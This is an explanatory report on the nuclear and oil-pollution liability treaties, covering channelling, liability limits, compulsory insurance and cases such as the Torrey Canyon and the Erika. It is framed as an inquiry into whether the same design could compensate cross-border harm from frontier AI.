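# Nuclear and oil-pollution liability conventions, and whether their design could compensate cross-border harm from frontier AI

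## The treaties and the problem they address

Nuclear and oil-pollution liability conventions are treaties that settle in advance who must pay, and how much, when a reactor accident or tanker spill harms people in another country. They also settle which court hears the claims and what further money is available once the liable party has paid its share. The first nuclear convention dates from 1960 and the first oil convention from 1969. States have revised both groups of treaties several times, often because an accident had shown the sums to be too small. The treaties' long use makes them an obvious model to examine for compensating people whom frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) harms outside the developer's country.

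### The victim without a treaty

Without a treaty, someone who suffers damage from an accident abroad can rely only on ordinary tort law, the private law under which people claim damages for harm. The defendant is a foreign company, perhaps one of several involved in the accident. The claimant must usually prove that this company was at fault, and the company will hold most of the evidence. It may be unclear which country's courts can hear the case. Even if the claimant wins, the courts of the company's home country may not enforce the judgment, or the company may have no money left to pay it.

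The wreck of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* involved most of these difficulties. On 18 March 1967 the ship ran aground between Land's End and the Isles of Scilly carrying about 120,000 tons of crude oil. The oil fouled 120 miles of the Cornish coast and 50 miles of the coast of Normandy. *Ships that Changed the Law*, by the Australian judge Steven Rares (2017), describes how the British and French governments tried to recover their costs. The ship's owner was a Bermudian company in which an American oil company had a share. The ship flew the Liberian flag, had an Italian master and crew, and was on charter to British Petroleum.

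To sue the owner in England, the claimants needed some hold over it, and the usual way to get one was to arrest the ship. Because this ship had sunk, the British government issued a writ that named the owner's two other tankers and waited for one of them to come within reach. In July 1967 the *Lake Palourde* stopped in Singapore to collect two coils of wire rope, and within minutes a British government lawyer and a court officer had boarded it and fixed a warrant to the mast. Its insurer put up a bond of 8.4 million US dollars to release it. French officials pursued the tanker to the three-mile limit but failed to catch it, and France had to wait another year, until it called at Rotterdam. Both governments needed luck to bring the owner before a court, and a Cornish hotel keeper would have had a much poorer chance.

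Proving fault was the next obstacle. In an English case from the 1950s, the town of Southport sued over 400 tons of oil discharged to save a stranded tanker, and the House of Lords rejected the claim because the town had not proved negligence. The *Torrey Canyon*'s master had clearly made mistakes, but it was uncertain whether he and his crew worked for the owner or for the long-term charterer. The owner's lawyers also told one private claimant that most of the oil had escaped because the British government bombed the wreck. Even if the governments had won, English law would have allowed the owner to limit its liability to about £1.75 million, roughly a quarter of what they were seeking, and there were other claimants as well. The governments settled for £3 million in November 1969, which Rares describes as inadequate for the damage.

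### Civil liability and state liability

Governments can deal with this by treaty in two ways. Under civil liability, the company that caused the harm pays the victims, who claim against it in a national court. Under state liability, one state pays another, and victims depend on their own government to bring the claim and pass on the money.

The 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects is the standard example of state liability. Article II makes a state that launches a space object "absolutely liable" for damage the object causes on the ground. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up, and claimed 6,041,174.70 dollars of that (its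 statement of claim is in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1981, on the website of Japan's space agency, JAXA). According to *After the Fall*, a legal analysis in the McGill Law Journal, Canada left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway, and did not ask for interest. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million dollars, without expressly acknowledging liability.

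Canada recovered only about half of its already modest claim for Cosmos 954, after three years, even though the strictest possible liability rule applied and the Soviet Union admitted the satellite was its own. State liability removes the problems of finding a court and of a bankrupt defendant, but it leaves compensation to diplomats and gives injured people no claim of their own. The case does not show how well such money would reach private victims, since Canada claimed only its own costs.

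The nuclear and oil treaties follow the civil liability model. Under some nuclear treaties, governments contribute money at the higher levels of compensation, but that money tops up what victims are entitled to claim from a company.

### How the two families began

The nuclear treaties addressed a problem of investment as well as compensation. On the usual account, reactor suppliers and insurers in the 1950s would not proceed without a legal limit on their liability. The official explanations of the treaties fit that account. States negotiated the Vienna Convention under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body. The IAEA's *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* explains that without a limit, the worst accident could bring larger liabilities than any before it, and operators would find it very difficult to get insurance. The Nuclear Energy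 Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official commentary on that treaty, lists among its aims sparing operators "an excessive liability burden" and exempting the firms that build and supply the plants.

British insurers formed a pool for nuclear risks in 1956, and other countries modelled theirs on it, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, an industry account. A group of mainly western European states then adopted the Paris Convention in 1960, and the Vienna Convention, open to all states, followed in 1963. According to the Paris commentary, an accident in one country can do significant damage in several neighbouring ones, radiation injury may take many years to appear, and victims would have great difficulty proving which of several firms was legally liable. The treaties were therefore a bargain that gave victims a certain,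 insured defendant in exchange for predictable liability for the industry.

Accounts of the oil conventions usually start with the *Torrey Canyon*, with some justice. Britain took the matter to what is now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, before it had settled its own claim. An IMO legal committee and the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, each prepared a draft, and in November 1969 a conference in Brussels adopted the International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage (CLC). One of the drafters was Lord Devlin, who as the trial judge in the Southport case had found that the common law gave the town no remedy. But Griggs, in *"Torrey Canyon", 45 Years On*, rejects the idea that the law came from this one wreck. Much of the damage from tanker spills off the Cape of Good Hope in the mid-1960s went uncompensated.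 Those spills had already led to calls for every tanker on that route to carry proof of insurance, and the oil industry feared that if South Africa legislated, other states would copy it.

Strict liability was among the most disputed points at the 1969 Brussels conference. A working group of the Comité Maritime International had summarised the case against it, which was that the concept was foreign to the law of the sea and that oil cargoes, unlike nuclear hazards, were not dangerous enough to call for special rules. The conference adopted strict liability anyway, so the states present did not require a hazard to be comparable to a reactor accident. This precedent is relevant to arguments that a newer activity is not dangerous enough for special treatment.

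The CLC did not resolve complaints that its compensation would often be too small and that full compensation would be too heavy a burden for shipowners alone. States responded in 1971 with a second treaty, which set up a fund financed by the oil industry. The International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds' *1971 Commemorative Brochure* (2018) records that this first fund dealt with 20 incidents in its first five years and had paid almost £40 million after ten. However, the money was often insufficient. New versions of both treaties, adopted in 1992, took effect on 30 May 1996, and an optional Supplementary Fund followed in 2003. By 2025 the IOPC Funds had been involved in nearly 160 incidents and had paid out about 1 billion US dollars, according to their *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), which also contains the current treaty texts.

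### Five shared rules

Both families of conventions are based on the same five rules. Four address problems the claimants faced in 1967, while the fifth, the limit on liability, addresses a problem for the industry and its insurers.

Under strict liability, a victim has to prove the damage and its cause but not fault. The nuclear treaties call this liability "absolute", but both the nuclear and the oil-pollution treaties allow exceptions. A nuclear operator is not liable for damage from armed conflict or insurrection. A shipowner has the same defences and others, including that a third party who intended to cause damage was wholly responsible for it.

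Channelling puts all liability for an accident on one named party and bars or restricts claims against others. In the nuclear treaties that party is the operator, the licensed holder of the installation, and nobody else is liable to the victims. In the oil treaties it is the ship's registered owner, and the CLC bars claims against the crew, the pilot, charterers, managers and salvors unless they caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result. The rule spares victims a search for the right defendant and lets insurers put all their capacity behind one policy.

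A liability limit, or cap, is the most that the liable party must pay for one accident. The CLC bases the cap on the ship's tonnage, and an owner who personally caused the damage through intent or recklessness loses the cap's protection. The revised nuclear treaties instead set a minimum amount that each state must make available, and a state may set a higher limit for its operators or no limit.

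Compulsory insurance ensures that there is money to pay claims. Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must have insurance or another financial guarantee up to the owner's liability limit, and must carry a certificate proving it. Member states must require this cover for every such ship that uses their ports, including ships registered in states outside the treaty. Victims may claim directly against the insurer, who cannot use the owner's bankruptcy as a defence. Nuclear operators must also hold cover up to the amount set in national law, and they generally cannot get an operating licence without it.

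The last rule decides which court hears the claims. Nuclear claims go to the courts of the state where the accident happened, while oil claims go to the courts of any state where the damage happened. If oil from a wreck in British waters reaches Normandy, a French hotel keeper can sue in France. If a Belgian reactor contaminates a French farm, the farmer has to sue in Belgium, under Belgian law but on the same terms as a Belgian. The IAEA defends the single court on the ground that sharing out the compensation fairly might be impossible if courts in several countries gave judgments on one accident. The CLC deals with the same problem by having the shipowner deposit the full amount of the liability limit with one court, which alone divides it among the claimants in proportion to their losses. Other member states must recognise a final CLC judgment, except where the claimant obtained it by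 fraud or the defendant had no fair hearing, and they may not reopen the merits.

### Layers of money

A limit leaves the losses above it unpaid, so most of these treaties place further money on top. The structure is the same everywhere, though the number of layers varies:

```
Victim's claim
  -> the liable party and its insurer, up to the liability limit
       -> pooled money from industry or governments, up to a fixed total
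            -> nothing more under the treaties
```

The table lists the treaties in use, with the later year in brackets where states have replaced a treaty with a new version. Most of the amounts are in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, worth a little over 1.4 US dollars in 2026. The CLC originally used a gold-based unit, the Poincaré franc, and moved to the SDR through a protocol in force since 1981 (IMO, *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage (CLC)*). The oil entries are based on the IOPC Funds' treaty texts, the Paris and Brussels entries on the Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021), and the other nuclear entries on the IAEA and the World Nuclear Association.

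| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Who pays | Total available for one accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLC | 1969 (1992) | 1975 (1996) | Registered owner and its insurer | 4.51 million SDR for the smallest ships, rising with tonnage to 89.77 million SDR |
| 1992 Fund Convention | 1992, replacing the 1971 treaty | 1996 | Companies that receive oil by sea | 203 million SDR, including the owner's payment |
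| Supplementary Fund Protocol | 2003 | 2005 | Companies that receive oil by sea, in the states that join | 750 million SDR, including the two layers below |
| Paris Convention | 1960 (2004) | 1968 (2022) | Nuclear operator and its insurer | At least €700 million |
| Brussels Supplementary Convention | 1963 (2004) | 1974 (2022) | The state where the installation lies, then all member states together | €1.5 billion, including the operator's payment |
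| Vienna Convention | 1963 (1997) | 1977 (2003) | Nuclear operator and its insurer, with public money where national law provides it | At least 5 million US dollars (original version) or 300 million SDR (revised version) |
| Joint Protocol | 1988 | 1992 | Nobody; it links the Paris and Vienna Conventions | No money of its own |
| Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC) | 1997 | 2015 | Operator or its state for the first layer, then all member states together | About 600 million SDR if membership were widespread |

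The Joint Protocol widens the group of people who can claim but adds no money. If an accident in a Paris state harms people in a Vienna state, and both states have joined the Protocol, those people can claim under the Paris Convention, and vice versa. The CSC total is an IAEA estimate that assumes widespread membership. By the World Nuclear Association's count, only twelve states had ratified by April 2026, so the real sum would probably be lower. The original Vienna figure still applies because many states have never ratified the 1997 revision.

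The oil treaties provide successive layers of compensation, and each state chooses how many to join. After a large tanker spill, claimants in a state that has joined only the CLC would share at most 89.77 million SDR (somewhat under 130 million US dollars). If the state also belonged to both funds, they could share up to 750 million SDR in total (a little over 1 billion dollars).

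## Choosing the party that must pay

Every layer of compensation in these treaties depends on the liability of one named party, and the negotiators had several to choose from. A reactor accident may involve the company that runs the plant, its designer, the makers of its parts and the carrier of its fuel. A tanker spill may involve the registered owner, a manager, a chain of charterers, the society that certified the hull and the company whose oil was on board. In both fields the negotiators chose a party directly tied to the reactor or the ship. They differed on how far to protect the other parties from liability, and courts and legislatures have argued about that ever since.

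### The nuclear operator

Ordinary tort law would let a farmer with contaminated land sue the manufacturer of a defective valve as well as the company running the reactor. Article II.5 of the Vienna Convention removes the claim against the manufacturer, even if the manufacturer was negligent. Lawyers call this legal channelling, and the IAEA describes it as unique to nuclear law. The rule also protects the operator, because victims cannot use general tort law to avoid the convention and its liability limit. The annex to the IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (CSC) imposes the same rule on states outside the Paris and Vienna Conventions.

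The installation state, where the plant is located, designates the operator, usually the licence holder. The supplier often runs a new reactor during testing, so the regulator has to name the liable party for that period. An operator that is a state body cannot plead immunity from suit. When one operator sends fuel to another, the sender stays liable until the receiver assumes liability under a written contract or, if the contract does not specify when, takes charge of the material. If an accident involves several operators and their shares of the damage cannot reasonably be separated, a victim can claim the whole sum from any of them, up to that operator's limit.

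An operator that has paid the victims may want to recover the money from a supplier. The Vienna Convention and the CSC annex allow this right of recourse in only two situations. The first is when a written contract expressly provides for it. The second is when an individual intended to cause the damage, and the IAEA notes that the operator can then recover only from that individual, not from their employer. A supplier whose gross negligence caused the accident therefore pays nothing unless it agreed to in advance.

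The justification is that if operators could recover freely from suppliers, every supplier would have to insure against a risk that the operator had already insured. Diplomacy also played a part, since according to the IAEA, governments whose companies exported fuel and equipment worried about claims against those companies and against themselves.

Fault still has a limited role under Article IX of the CSC, which lets the installation state pass a law to recover public compensation money from an operator that was at fault. States that paid into the international fund can also share in any recourse the operator has against others. Neither provision creates a claim against a negligent supplier that did not agree to a recourse clause.

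### The American variant

The United States passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, before either convention existed. Under the Act, victims can still sue anyone who is liable under ordinary tort law, including the reactor's designer and the maker of a valve. The operator's financial cover then pays on behalf of whoever is found liable, an arrangement called economic channelling. Because the money comes from one place even when a case has many defendants, insurers do not have to cover the same accident several times.

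That difference kept the United States out of the Paris and Vienna Conventions. The State Department's report to the president, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2002), explains that neither treaty takes account of the American tort system, which is based on the laws of the individual states. As a result, American companies that sold abroad had no treaty protection, and victims of a foreign accident could sue them in the country of the accident, in other countries where the damage occurred, and in the United States.

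When governments negotiated the CSC in the 1990s, they needed the United States, because a worldwide fund without the largest nuclear power producer would have been short of money. The solution was a "grandfather clause" in Article 2 of the CSC annex. It treats a country's law as good enough if, on 1 January 1995, that law already did the following and has continued to do so:

- imposed strict liability for accidents that cause substantial nuclear damage off the site;
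- required cover for anyone other than the operator who is legally liable for the damage;
- made at least 1,000 million SDR available for an accident at a civil nuclear power plant, and at least 300 million SDR for other civil installations.

Although the wording is general, the IAEA says that only the United States appears to have had such a law on that date. Countries that adopted one later cannot use the clause. American courts must still apply the annex, including legal channelling, if they have jurisdiction over an accident abroad that the Price-Anderson Act does not cover.

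The CSC requires an ordinary member to guarantee 300 million SDR at the national level, but requires more than three times as much from a state that leaves suppliers open to suit. A regime that copies this clause would also need large cover if the cover is to protect suppliers as well as pay victims.

### The registered owner of the ship

The party with the most money in a tanker spill is often the oil company. The 1969 Brussels conference was divided over whether shipowners or cargo owners should be liable. It chose the ship's registered owner and passed a resolution calling for a fund paid into by cargo interests, which a 1971 treaty created.

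The oil conventions make the shipowner liable for practical reasons. The owner's name is on a public register, whereas the oil may change hands several times during a voyage, so claimants could spend years finding out who owned it on the day of the spill. Port officials can check an insurance certificate that belongs to a particular ship, and shipowners already had mutual insurers, the P&I clubs, to provide the cover. Compulsory insurance also makes the owner's own wealth much less important, which helps because many tankers belong to a company with no other assets. However, such a company may have little say over how the ship is maintained and used.

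The original CLC protected the owner's servants and agents, but not independent firms such as managers and charterers. This left room for large claims outside the convention. After the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* was wrecked on the coast of Brittany in 1978, French claimants sued the American oil group that controlled it in a federal court in Chicago. The United States had not joined the CLC. In 1992 the claimants won about 200 million US dollars including interest, many times what they would have received under the CLC.

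The 1992 Civil Liability Convention protects many more parties from pollution claims than the 1969 version did, adding charterers, managers, the ship's operator, salvors, others who perform services for the ship, and people who take measures to prevent pollution. Anyone who caused the damage intentionally or recklessly loses this protection. The cargo owner and the shipbuilder are not on the list, so claims against them depend on ordinary law. The shipowner keeps its right of recourse against third parties.

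Oil channelling is looser than nuclear channelling because victims of a spill can claim against a reckless charterer, whereas the nuclear rule protects even a reckless supplier from such claims.

### The *Erika* and the charterer's liability

The *Erika* case tested the protected list. The ship, a 24-year-old Maltese-flagged tanker carrying about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999. Nearly 20,000 tonnes escaped and polluted some 400 kilometres of the French Atlantic coast. The registered owner was a small Maltese company, Tevere Shipping. RINA, an Italian classification society (a body that inspects ships and certifies their condition), had certified the ship, and a subsidiary of the French oil company Total had chartered it.

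The treaties provided about €185 million, of which the owner's share was only about €13 million. Because early estimates suggested that this would not be enough, the French state and Total agreed to be paid only after the other claimants. The owner's insurer and the 1992 Fund paid €129.7 million on about 5,900 claims, and the state recovered only part of its costs from them.

French criminal procedure offered another route, because victims can join a prosecution and claim damages from the people convicted, and the CLC governs compensation claims, not criminal liability. In January 2008 the Paris criminal court convicted four defendants of causing pollution: the owner's representative, the head of the management company, RINA and Total. It fined RINA and Total the maximum of €375,000 each and ordered the four jointly to pay €192.8 million in damages, including €153.9 million to the French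 state. The judges found that Total had been careless in vetting the ship. Total invoked the CLC's protection for charterers, but the court held that the charterer was its subsidiary, not Total.

In March 2010 the appeal court upheld all four convictions and raised the damages to about €200 million, but it excused Total from paying them. It held that Total was the real charterer, and so was on the protected list, and that its carelessness in vetting the ship did not amount to recklessness. On 25 September 2012 France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, accepted that a charterer in Total's position could rely on the CLC, but ruled that Total had lost this protection by being reckless. It upheld RINA's liability on the same ground. Total had already paid most of the damages after the 2008 judgment, so the final ruling's main effect was to settle the law.

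Three courts gave three different answers on whether the CLC protected Total, the last almost 13 years after the spill. The exception for recklessness let French victims claim compensation from a company that could pay, and Spanish courts later made a similar finding against the owner of the *Prestige*. But a charterer could not have predicted the outcome from the 1992 text, and channelling is supposed in large part to make liability predictable.

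A second case from the same spill bypassed the CLC without any need to prove recklessness. The municipality of Mesquer, on the Atlantic coast, had spent about €69,000 on cleaning up and sued two Total companies under European waste law, which makes producers and holders of waste pay for its disposal. The French courts asked the European Court of Justice whether that law applied. In *Commune de Mesquer* (24 June 2008), the Court held that heavy fuel oil sold as fuel is a product, but becomes waste once it has spilled, mixed with water and sediment and drifted ashore. A national court could treat the company that sold the oil and chartered the ship as a producer of that waste if the company had contributed to the risk of a spill, for instance by its choice of ship.

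The European Community had not joined the CLC, though many of its members had. The Court also held that a member state could apply the CLC's limits and exemptions to the shipowner and the charterer. But if this left clean-up costs that the Fund did not cover, national law had to make the producer of the oil pay the rest, provided that its conduct had contributed to the risk of pollution. The French Cour de cassation then sent the municipality's claim back to a lower court. *Commune de Mesquer* shows that a treaty's ban on claims for "pollution damage" may not stop a claim for the same costs under another name, and that a later body of law may bind the same states more strongly than the treaty does.

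### India's supplier clause

India challenged nuclear channelling with its Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010. The Act made the operator liable to victims, as the conventions do, but section 17 gave the operator three grounds of recourse. Two of them, a written contract and intent to cause damage, matched the conventions. The third, section 17(b), covered accidents resulting from an act of the supplier or its employees, including the supply of defective equipment or substandard services. Many Indians remembered how little compensation followed the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal. According to The South First's *Modi's SHANTI Bill promises peace for nuclear suppliers*, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), then in opposition, joined the Left in resisting attempts to weaken section 17(b).

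Article 10 of the CSC annex allows national law to give recourse "only" if a contract provides for it or the incident was caused intentionally, so section 17(b) was hard to reconcile with it. India still joined the CSC in 2016, and its government maintained that the act was compatible, but foreign suppliers were not reassured. *SHANTI Act*, a note by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, says that the 2010 act exposed suppliers to open-ended liability and was a key factor in keeping foreign reactor companies away.

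Suppliers' exposure was not strictly open-ended, because an operator can recover only what it has paid, and the 2010 act capped the operator's liability at 15 billion rupees, well under 200 million US dollars. The larger uncertainty probably came from section 46, which preserved other legal proceedings and which suppliers feared victims might use to sue them directly. The two governments tried to solve the problem with an insurance pool in 2015, but *Back in Play*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the pool attracted little support because companies disliked both the cost of the insurance and the liability that remained.

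In December 2025 India, under a BJP-led government, replaced the 2010 act with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. Section 16 drops the supplier ground, which the BJP had defended 15 years earlier, and leaves recourse only where a contract provides for it or the damage was intentional, in line with the CSC. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill promises peace for nuclear suppliers*, a critical account, reports that the new act also omits the old section 46 and bars the civil courts from matters that the act assigns to its own claims bodies. The act doubles the operator's cap for the largest plants to 30 billion rupees, according to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025), so their operators could owe more and have fewer parties to recover it from.

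The change is not yet settled. The government was still drafting the detailed rules in late July 2026, according to the Financial Express' *From 8.78 GW to 100 GW*. In August India's Supreme Court asked the government to respond to a petition that challenges the liability caps and the exemption of suppliers. The Chief Justice remarked at the hearing, without issuing a ruling, that a cap set by Parliament "does not bar the courts", according to The Indian Express' *Are courts precluded from granting fair compensation for nuclear mishaps*.

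The table sets the different rules side by side.

| Scheme | Whom victims can sue | From whom the party that paid can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention and CSC annex | The operator, and its insurer where national law allows | Anyone who agreed to it in a written contract; an individual who intended the damage |
| United States | Anyone liable under ordinary tort law, with the operator's cover paying | Seldom an issue, since the same cover protects the others |
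| CLC (1992) | The registered owner and its insurer; protected persons only for intent or recklessness; others under ordinary law | Anyone liable to the owner under ordinary law |
| India, 2010 act | The operator | As under the Vienna Convention, plus a supplier at fault |
| India, 2025 act | The operator | As under the Vienna Convention |

### Is the immunity worth it?

The insurance argument for channelling supports a single source of money, but immunity for everyone else needs a further reason. The American scheme also concentrates the insurers' money in one policy, without giving anyone immunity.

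Germany's first atomic energy act, in 1959, used economic channelling because removing a victim's claim against someone at fault went against ordinary principles of liability. Germany, Austria and Greece also attached a reservation to the Paris Convention. It let them keep other parties liable, provided that the operator's insurance or state funds fully covered those parties, including the cost of defending unjustified claims. Germany switched to legal channelling in 1975, when the Paris Convention took effect there.

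Austria went further in its objection, and has not dropped it. The country has no working nuclear power plant, but there are reactors close to its borders. It never ratified the Paris Convention, and its 1999 nuclear liability act makes operators liable without limit while leaving victims free to sue suppliers and others under general law. The bargain looks poor for Austria, because its people would give up claims to help an industry that their country has rejected. One weakness of its law is that a judgment is only useful where the defendant has assets, and the Vienna Convention does not oblige its members to enforce judgments from a country outside it.

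These doubts had spread by 1999, when lawyers, officials and insurers met in Budapest to discuss reform. The foreword to the record of that meeting, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reform of Civil Nuclear Liability* (2000), notes that critics were attacking principles long treated as fundamental, including channelling. The low liability limits drew even more criticism.

Supporters of immunity can cite the U.S. Senate papers, which argue that even baseless claims can be expensive to defend. The papers also say that fear of liability made major American companies hold back from helping to make Soviet-designed reactors safer. If so, exposure to lawsuits kept competent suppliers away from the plants that most needed them. The papers were making the case for ratifying the CSC, so they had reason to stress this effect. It is still plausible, because a large company with assets to lose has more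 to fear from a foreign court than a small one that can go bankrupt.

Critics reply that a supplier which cannot be sued has less reason to be careful. Rathore (2026), in *Shared Liability*, argues that India's section 17(b) was a critical incentive for safety because suppliers knew they might have to pay. The Indian record cannot settle the question, because no American company built a reactor there under the 2010 act and no accident tested the clause. The *Erika* is better evidence for the critics. French courts found fault with Total, which chose the ship, and RINA, the society that inspected it. Both had a chance to stop the voyage, but the treaty put the liability on a small company in Malta. The case shows where the incentives were weak, but not how much more carefully Total or RINA would have acted if the law had been clear.

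Channelling liability to one party hurts victims only when the channelled money is not enough, because the immunity of others then removes defendants who could have paid the rest. Suppliers therefore benefit most from immunity in the most harmful accidents. In *Who Pays?*, Suttenberg (2016) imagines a severe accident at a privately owned French reactor that contaminates the Black Forest. The clean-up could easily exceed the operator's insurance and assets. Germany would then have to bear the rest itself or bring a claim against France under general international law, which Suttenberg thinks it should win, but only after years of litigation. He finds the conventions workable for cross-border environmental damage of less than about 1 billion US dollars and increasingly untenable above it.

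To channel liability without this result, drafters can keep claims alive against parties who act recklessly, as in the CLC, though this brings the uncertainty seen in the *Erika* case. They can require much larger cover, as the CSC does for the United States. They can also leave rights of recourse to contract, although a supplier with few competitors may refuse the clause. That difficulty would matter for AI, where a few developers supply a very large number of deployers.

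The American plan for joining the CSC suggests another option, which is to make suppliers pay part of the cost of an accident without letting victims sue them. The administration proposed that, for accidents covered by the CSC but not by the Price-Anderson Act, American nuclear suppliers would pay into a pool to reimburse the United States for its contribution to the international fund. According to the U.S. Senate papers, suppliers would owe nothing until such an accident happened. The plan would encourage safety less than making each supplier liable for its own mistakes, because careful and careless suppliers would pay into the same pool.

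## Setting the liability limit and requiring insurance

Channelling helps victims only if the liable party has an insurer that can pay. Insurers want to know the most they can lose on one accident, so the conventions set the liability limit and the insurance requirement together.

### The tanker formula

Under Article V of the 1992 CLC, the owner of any ship of up to 5,000 gross tons can limit its liability to 4.51 million SDR. A larger ship adds 631 SDR for each further ton, up to a ceiling of 89.77 million SDR. (Gross tonnage measures the internal volume of a ship, not the weight of its cargo.) For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, the calculation is:

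```
4,510,000 + (100,000 - 5,000) x 631 = 64,455,000 SDR
```

At 1.44 US dollars to the SDR, that is about 93 million dollars. The formula reaches the ceiling at about 140,000 gross tons, so all tankers above that size have the same limit. The table applies the formula to the example and to two tankers whose tonnage appears in the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report*.

| Ship | Gross tonnage | Owner's limit (SDR) | In US dollars, about |
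|---|---|---|---|
| *Princess Empress* (Philippines, 2023) | 508 | 4,510,000 | 6.5 million |
| *Bow Jubail* (Netherlands, 2018) | 23,196 | 15,991,676 | 23 million |
| Example above | 100,000 | 64,455,000 | 93 million |
| Any larger ship from about 140,000 tons | | 89,770,000 | 129 million |

A ship's tonnage appears in its papers, so the insurer knows its exposure when it writes the policy and a court can work out the limit on the day of the accident. But tonnage is a poor guide to harm. The *Princess Empress* was a tiny tanker that sank off a fishing coast, and by the end of 2025 the 1992 Fund had paid about 2.4 billion Philippine pesos (some 40 million US dollars) over the accident, about six times the owner's limit. A similar formula for AI developers would need a measure as easy to check as tonnage, and preferably one that tracks damage better.

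The treaty, as published by the IOPC Funds, has a quick procedure for raising these amounts. A quarter of the member states can propose a rise. The IMO's Legal Committee can then adopt it by a two-thirds majority of the member states present and voting, if at least half of all member states are present. The rise counts as accepted after 18 months unless a quarter of the states have objected, and it takes effect 18 months after that. It also binds states that objected, unless they leave the treaty.

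The procedure also protects shipowners and insurers from sudden increases. The committee cannot consider a new rise until five years after the last one took effect, and no limit may exceed either three times its 1992 level or its 1992 level plus 6 per cent a year, compounded from January 1993. States have used the procedure once for the CLC. In October 2000 they agreed a rise of about 50 per cent, close to the most the rules then allowed, which took effect in November 2003 and set the present amounts. The threefold cap is now the lower of the two, so the procedure could raise the ceiling to at most 179.1 million SDR, about double today's figure. A larger increase would need a new treaty conference.

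### When the owner loses the limit

The owner loses the limit only if the claimant proves that the owner itself acted with intent or recklessness. A mistake by the captain or ordinary carelessness in the owner's office is not enough. The 1969 version was easier on claimants because an owner lost the limit through personal fault. In 1992 states raised the limits and made them much harder to break.

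Claimants who break the limit may also gain little money. Under Article VII, the insurer can still rely on the limit when the owner has lost it, so a claimant who proves recklessness can pursue the owner's other assets, if any, but cannot get more from the insurer under the CLC.

If an owner deposits the limit with a court, in cash or as a bank guarantee, claimants also lose the right to pursue its other property, and courts in every member state must release any ship they have arrested over the spill. Under this rule, the *Torrey Canyon*'s owner could have protected its remaining tankers with a single deposit, and France could have claimed against that deposit instead of waiting a year for the *Lake Palourde* to reach Rotterdam. The protection applies only if the claimant has access to the court that holds the money and the money is actually available for the claim.

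### The nuclear minimums

The CLC limit is the same in every member state, whereas the nuclear conventions fix only a floor.

The 1963 Vienna Convention set the minimum liability limit at 5 million US dollars, defined by the dollar's gold value on 29 April 1963, which was 35 dollars an ounce. The minimum is therefore worth about 143,000 ounces of gold, or several hundred million dollars at recent prices. A state that reads the figure as 5 million ordinary dollars offers victims a small fraction of that. The 1997 revision avoided this problem by using the SDR, and raised the minimum to 300 million SDR. Under the revision, a state may make the operator liable for only 150 million SDR of this if public money covers the rest.

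The revised Paris Convention raised the minimum liability limit from 5 million SDR (about €6 million) to €700 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights* (2021). States may set lower limits, down to €70 million for low-risk installations and €80 million for transport of nuclear material. A small research reactor could not cause as much damage as a power plant, and its operator might not be able to afford the same insurance.

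States adopted these new Paris amounts on 12 February 2004, but the amounts took effect only on 1 January 2022, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Protocol to Amend the Paris Convention on Nuclear Third Party Liability*. The rise in the CLC limits took three years. The two increases are not fully comparable, because the Paris protocol also extended the deadline for injury claims from 10 to 30 years and widened the kinds of damage covered. Still, the Paris states had to ratify their increase one by one, whereas the CLC states only had to refrain from objecting. The CLC procedure is worth considering for any new scheme whose sums may soon be too low.

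A state can set its limit above the required minimum, as the United Kingdom chose to do. Until the end of 2021, British operators were liable for up to £140 million per accident. The UK government's *Ratification of the UK's Nuclear Third-Party Liability Regime* (2022) announced that their limit would rise to €1.2 billion over the next few years. That is about seven times the old limit and €500 million more than the Paris Convention requires. The gradual increase gives operators and their insurers time to find the extra cover.

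Germany, Switzerland, Japan, Austria and Sweden set no limit on nuclear operators' liability, and Finland sets none for damage on its own territory. But no insurer sells a policy without an upper limit, so these countries also have to set a sum that the operator must be able to pay. That sum is €2.5 billion for a power reactor in Germany and 120 billion yen for a power plant site in Japan. Above it, victims depend on what the operator owns and on whether its government helps pay.

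### How compulsory cover works

The CLC enforces insurance through a certificate that travels with the ship. The system works in five steps:

1. The owner obtains insurance, or another guarantee such as one from a bank, equal to the ship's liability limit.
2. The state where the ship is registered checks the cover and issues a certificate that names the ship, the owner and the insurer. If that state is outside the treaty, any member state may issue the certificate.
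3. The ship carries the certificate, and the authority that keeps the register holds a copy. An insurer that wants to end the cover early must give that authority three months' notice.
4. Member states check the certificates of tankers in their ports. They must accept each other's certificates, but a state that doubts an insurer's finances can ask the issuing state for consultations.
5. After a spill, victims can claim directly against the insurer.

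The last step is valuable because it limits the insurer's grounds for refusing a claim. An insurer can normally refuse to pay if the customer has not paid the premium or gave false information when applying, but it cannot use either defence against victims of a spill. It can still rely on the liability limit and on the defences that the owner would have had, such as war, and it can refuse to pay if the owner caused the damage by wilful misconduct.

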